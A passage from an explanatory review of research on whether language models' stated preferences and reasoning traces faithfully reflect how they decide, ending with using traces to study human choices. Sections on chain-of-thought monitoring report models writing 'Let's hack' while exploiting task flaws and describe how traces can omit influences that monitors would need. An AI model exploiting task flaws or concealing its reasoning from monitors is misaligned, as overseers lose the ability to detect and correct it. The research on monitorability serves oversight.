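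total = Σ wᵢxᵢ,

where wᵢ is the weight on an attribute and xᵢ is the option's value for that attribute, put on a common scale.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing the models the weights behind those choices. They used a new set of the models' choices to estimate the weights the models had learned, then asked the models to state their weights in separate conversations, where they couldn't look back at their choices. The models couldn't guess the weights from common sense either, because Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

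The stated weights correlated about 0.5 with those the models actually used. For the original models, which had not learned the preferences, the correlations were close to zero (0.10 and −0.01). The researchers then trained the models on correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half. They also tested the models on 100 new characters, whose preferences the models had to infer on their own.

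| Correlation between stated and used weights | GPT-4o, before → after training on reports | GPT-4o-mini, before → after training on reports |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences learned from the researchers' examples | 0.54 → 0.74 | 0.50 → 0.75 |
| The models' own preferences for new characters | 0.46 → 0.71 | 0.40 → 0.70 |

The second row shows that the training did more than teach the models to recite weights the researchers had given them. But every test involved weighing five attributes, so the results don't show whether the same training would help models report other kinds of reasoning.

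Plunkett and colleagues did not measure how well a reader could predict choices from the stated weights, but the correlations allow a rough estimate. If the weights average zero and the options differ about equally and independently on every attribute, two sets of weights with correlation r pick the same option in a share of cases equal to

1 − arccos(r) ÷ 180°.

For GPT-4o, this means a reader would predict about 68% of choices correctly before the training on reports and 77% after it, compared with 50% by guessing.

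The accuracy of the reports doesn't show how the models produced them. Plunkett and colleagues note that learning to choose by certain weights might also have taught the models to state those weights without inspecting their decision process. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) praise the experiment's controls but also treat stored self-knowledge as a possible explanation.

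### Right predictions from the wrong mechanism

Mayne and colleagues' results show that an explanation can help a reader predict a model's other answers without reporting how the model reached its answer. They replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The other model had no access to the original model's computation, yet its explanations were nearly as useful. For the GPT-5 family, the gain in prediction was 35.9% with a model's own explanations and 31.7% with explanations from another family. For Gemma 3, it was 35.0% and 33.2%.

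Across the five families, borrowed explanations provided 88% to 95% of the benefit. Most of the predictive value therefore seems to come from reasons any capable model would give for that answer. Similarly, outsiders in Nisbett and Wilson's research could guess what participants would report about themselves.

Mayne and colleagues attribute the remaining advantage to privileged self-knowledge. That is possible, but training shapes both how a model diagnoses heart disease and what it writes about heart disease. Its explanation could therefore match its general pattern of diagnoses better than another model's explanation would, even if it contained no information about how the model made this particular decision.

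An explanation can also describe a model's computation perfectly without helping anyone predict its other answers. Chen and colleagues give the example of a printout of all the model's internal numbers.

Researchers have to look inside the model to find out whether an accurate report shares a cause with the behaviour it describes. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) repeated the experiment on decision weights with the open model Qwen3-32B. Early in training, the model's choices followed the intended weights well (a correlation of 0.82), but its reports were poor (0.25). Later, the correlations were 0.92 for choices and 0.83 for reports, although the researchers had never trained the model to make these reports.

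Atkinson and colleagues then taught the early and late versions 32 new sets of preferences and measured which of the added parameters mattered for choosing and which for reporting. These parameters overlapped more in the models that reported accurately, with an average similarity of 0.34 compared with 0.08 in the others. This is good evidence that accurate reports often draw on the same stored preferences as the choices. But the two groups' similarity scores overlapped, and some models reported accurately with little sign of a shared mechanism. They suggest that such a model might be a "correct confabulator", which gives the right account through an unrelated mechanism. A reader could predict the model's choices from that account just as well as if the mechanism were shared.

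Training can also make an explanation predictive by changing the behaviour it describes. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) asked a model how it handled certain kinds of request and compared its stated rules with its responses. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, wrote that it would not respond to requests that promoted discrimination, but then agreed to argue that people should ignore non-Western thinkers.

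When the researchers trained only the stated rules, the rules came to match the model's existing behaviour, and another model's accuracy in predicting its refusals rose from 36% to 92%. When they trained the behaviour instead, the model followed its rules more closely. Its failure rate on HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, fell from 15.0% to 0.5%, and it did not refuse many more harmless requests.

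The second result is valuable for safety, but it doesn't mean the rules were accurate before the training, which changed the model's behaviour to match them. Measuring only how well explanations and behaviour match doesn't show which of them changed, so researchers also need to give the same requests to the model from before the training and compare its responses.

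## What are incomplete traces still good for?

Reasoning traces often leave out factors that influenced an answer, but researchers disagree about how much this matters. Some argue that a trace is not an explanation of the model, and others that it is still valuable evidence. These views conflict less than they seem to, and the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio co-wrote a paper supporting each.

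### The case against treating a trace as an explanation

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that traces are neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability (an understanding of how a model reaches its answers). They object to papers that present traces as a way to interpret the model. They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using traces did this, including 16 of the 42 on medicine and 17 of the 27 on autonomous systems.

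They would call a trace faithful only if it met three conditions:

- **Soundness:** the steps follow the rules of good reasoning for the task.
- **Causal relevance:** replacing a step with its opposite would change the answer.
- **Completeness:** the trace discloses every factor that mattered, though it needn't describe every internal operation.

A triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm has a perimeter of 30 cm. Suppose a prompt asks for the perimeter and includes a false hint that it is 32 cm, and the model copies 32 into its last step without mentioning the hint. The trace is unsound because the sum is wrong, and incomplete because it omits the hint.

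Barez and colleagues' best argument is that a model does many things in parallel, while written steps come one after another. To divide 24 by 3, a model might recall the answer, recognise 24 from the 8 times table and calculate the result, all at once. A trace that sets out a long division would describe at most one of these. If the mismatch comes from the model's basic design, better training may not remove it. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for this comes mainly from smaller models.

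The soundness condition is questionable because people and models can both reason badly. If a model ignored the probabilities in a gamble and its trace showed this, the trace would be accurate but unsound. Barez and colleagues would have to call it unfaithful, though it would be faithful by Jacovi and Goldberg's definition. Nwadike and colleagues more usefully treat faithfulness and validity as separate things to measure.

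Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers keep using traces for communication, but test them before relying on them as explanations. They also see some value in a trace whose steps affect the answer, even if it omits other influences, because it partly shows how the model decided.

### A trace as working memory

A trace can help a model reach an answer without describing how the model reached it. In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) compare the model to someone solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds. Between memory losses, the person can read the board and add one word. They would write down the results they needed later, but not the mental arithmetic that produced them. They might also use private abbreviations that an onlooker would misread.

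The whiteboard corresponds to the text so far, which is the only thing that carries information from one run of the model to the next. (Software usually stores earlier calculations to save time, but the model could recompute them from the text.)

Levy and colleagues give the example of a program that lists the Catalan numbers, which come up in counting problems: 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. The program uses the earlier numbers to calculate 42, but they don't show how it does this. It might multiply them in pairs and add the results:

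1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1 = 42.

Another formula for the same numbers uses only the last one, which it multiplies by 3 at this step. Nobody could tell from the list which formula the program used. But if a researcher changed the 2 to a 3, the first formula would give 47 and the second would still give 42. Researchers can therefore learn things by altering a trace that they couldn't learn by reading it.

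The program could also add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 when it reads them back. The list 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 would work just as well but would mislead a reader.

This example shows what is possible, not what language models actually do. Levy and colleagues suggest that training on ordinary language may lead models to use words with roughly their usual meanings. Lanham and colleagues' rewording test is also evidence against a private code. Levy and colleagues go too far when they say without qualification that traces are not faithful explanations. The evidence shows only that traces are often unfaithful, and more so for some models and tasks than others.

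*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) studies a similar problem using school mathematics questions, for which a program can check every step. It argues that if correct answers often come with invalid traces, an observer can't simply treat features of the trace as evidence of how the model reasoned.

### Evidence from traces that leave things out

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) agrees that traces are incomplete but argues that developers should still read them, mainly to catch harmful behaviour. Models that exploit flaws in a task have sometimes written "Let's hack" in their traces. A trace can also help researchers notice that a test is faulty, for example because the model has memorised the answers.

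They give two reasons why a trace might reveal such things. A hard task may take more consecutive steps than a model can complete in one run, so the model has to write some of them down. On easier tasks, a model may write out its reasoning from habit. Habit is less reliable, so when a model doesn't need to write anything, a harmless-looking trace is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

Bayes' rule shows how a trace can be a poor record and still be good evidence:

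new odds = old odds × (chance of this trace if the claim is true ÷ chance of it if the claim is false).

When a model's trace acknowledges a hint, that can be strong evidence that the hint influenced the answer, even if the model leaves out most such hints. In Anthropic's hint tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged about 25% of the hints that changed its answer. Suppose it also claims to have used a hint in 1% of cases where the hint had no influence, and a researcher initially puts the chance that a hint influenced a particular answer at 20%. That probability rises to 86% if the trace acknowledges the hint and falls only to 16% if it doesn't.

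METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) examines whether incomplete traces still contain enough information for developers to monitor models. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, gave three models mathematics problems they had failed ten times in a row, along with clues to the answers. The answers were whole numbers rather than multiple-choice options, which made them hard to guess, so a correct answer was good evidence that the model had used the clue.

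The 131 clues ranged from the answer itself to puzzles that a model could solve only by writing out steps. METR examined 21,272 attempts with clues that required written steps and found only three in which the model may have neither shown its steps nor mentioned the clue.

This standard is looser than the one in most hint tests. If the clue was "7 + 8 × 2", a trace could pass if it contained the calculation, even if it attributed the calculation to a dream. When METR required the trace to mention the clue, the models were not reliable even with complex clues.

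METR also had another model, o3, read the problems and traces without the clues and judge whether the first model had used a clue. It correctly identified 99.3% of the solutions that used a clue and 96.2% of those that didn't. It did almost as well when the clue was simple, so some traces that failed a faithfulness test still contained enough evidence to tell whether the model had used the clue.

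Such a warning is less reliable when the behaviour is rare. If models used clues in 100 of 10,000 solutions, these rates would produce about 99 correct warnings and 376 false ones. Only about a fifth of the warnings would be correct, which may be acceptable if someone checks each one.

METR acknowledges that its experiment was artificial. It instructed the models to use the clues, and the solutions with and without clues came from different kinds of prompt, which may have made them easier to tell apart. METR also expects that simple behaviour, such as agreeing with a user or letting an applicant's background affect a hiring decision, may leave no sign in the trace. Forecasting how many people will take a sure $27 is closer to these simple cases, because a model can answer directly. The three failures in 21,272 are therefore weak evidence of whether traces reveal how models make such forecasts.

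Traces may also become less informative. In the November 2026 OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues concluded that progress in training and architecture is likely to make models harder to monitor through their traces.

### What each claim would need

Much of the dispute comes from people making different claims about traces. Suppose a model forecasts that 60% of people will take the sure $27, and its trace cites their dislike of risk. A researcher could make any of these claims about it:

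| Claim | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The trace is a complete causal account | The model forecast 60% because of people's dislike of risk, and nothing else mattered | Changing that reason changes the forecast as the trace implies, and changing things the trace omits has no effect |
| The trace is a usable warning sign | If the trace mentions a published dataset, the model may have remembered the result | Rates of correct and false warnings in cases where researchers know the truth, and how common the problem is |
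| The trace contains a hypothesis worth testing | People take the $27 because they dislike risk | New choices by people, for which rival explanations predict different results |

Barez and colleagues reject the claim that a trace is a complete account of a model's reasoning, while Korbak and colleagues and METR defend using traces as warning signs. Hint tests that find many omissions are therefore strong evidence against completeness, but they don't show that traces are useless as warning signs.

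Researchers also disagree about how to test whether a trace is faithful. Zaman and Srivastava found that at least 80% of their small models' traces failed the hint test, then tested the failed traces in other ways. In one test, they made a model unlearn single steps of its reasoning and checked whether its direct answer changed. For one Llama model, at least half of the traces they could test contained a step that changed the answer when unlearned. But a trace could pass with just one such step, so the result shows that these traces were relevant, but not that they were complete.

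*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) found, in nine open models, that a trace can also improve an answer without showing when the model settled on that answer. This is a problem if the trace is treated as a complete account of how the model reached its answer, but not necessarily if it is used as a hypothesis about people.

### Using traces to study people's choices

A trace that misdescribes the model can still give researchers a good hypothesis about why people make the choices they do. The hypothesis then has to pass tests on people. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) describes traces that help prediction as the strongest evidence short of an explanation. It argues that to go further, researchers need "bridge evidence" that separates the proposed explanation from weaker ones that only sound reasonable.

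For the choice between a sure $27 and a gamble, traces might suggest that people dislike risk, that they notice the gamble usually pays $2 less, or that they avoid complicated options. Researchers could separate these explanations by offering different groups of people the same $27 against one of three gambles:

- **Original:** $25 with probability 0.9, or $92 with probability 0.1.
- **More complicated:** $25 with probability 0.9, or $91 or $93 with probability 0.05 each.
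- **Riskier:** $25 with probability 0.9, or $28 or $156 with probability 0.05 each.

All three have an expected value of $31.70 and pay less than $27 nine times out of ten. The standard deviation of the payoffs, a measure of risk, is about $20 for the first two and $29 for the third.

| Explanation | From original to more complicated | From more complicated to riskier |
|---|---|---|
| People dislike risk | Almost no change | Fewer take the gamble |
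| The gamble usually pays $2 less | No change | No change |
| People avoid complicated options | Fewer take the gamble | No change |

If more people took the riskier gamble than the more complicated one, none of these explanations would be enough by itself. The chance of winning $156 might attract some people. The researchers would also need enough participants to detect small differences and should write down the predictions before collecting the choices.

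The same gambles could also test whether the trace explains the model's predictions. If the model really relies on people's dislike of risk, it should predict that fewer people will choose the riskier gamble.

*Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) describes AUTOCOG, a system that automates much of this work. Language models argue for rival theories written as programs, design experiments to tell them apart, run the experiments on people recruited online and then write a new theory. Participants chose between options rated by experts of differing reliability, as in the *Centaur* example. The system found theories that predicted new behaviour better than either of the two it had started with. It kept or dropped theories based on people's choices, however convincingly the models had argued for them.

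*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) argues that traces in general are more informative when the answer has to depend on them, as when a forecast comes from a theory written as a program.

Before trusting a method on human data, researchers can test it on artificial choices generated by a known rule, as Zhu and colleagues did. They should use several rules, including unfamiliar ones, because a model may recognise a textbook effect more easily than a new one. They should also add about as much noise as human choices contain, then count how often the method finds the right rule and how often it adds causes that played no part. Success would show that the method can find rules like those tested, but people may follow a rule that nobody thought to include.

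Traces are also useful for spotting bad forecasts. If a trace contains a misread payoff or a claim to remember the dataset, the researcher should check that forecast or leave it out, using criteria set in advance. Even when a trace contains neither, the model may have misread a payoff or relied on its memory of the dataset.

A published study should report how accurate the forecasts were on new problems, compared with direct answers from a model with the same training. It should separately list the explanations it tested, including those that failed, and how well each predicted people's choices in the new experiments. If the researchers didn't test whether the model used its stated reasons, they can still report a well-supported explanation of people's choices, but they shouldn't make claims about how the model reached its forecasts.
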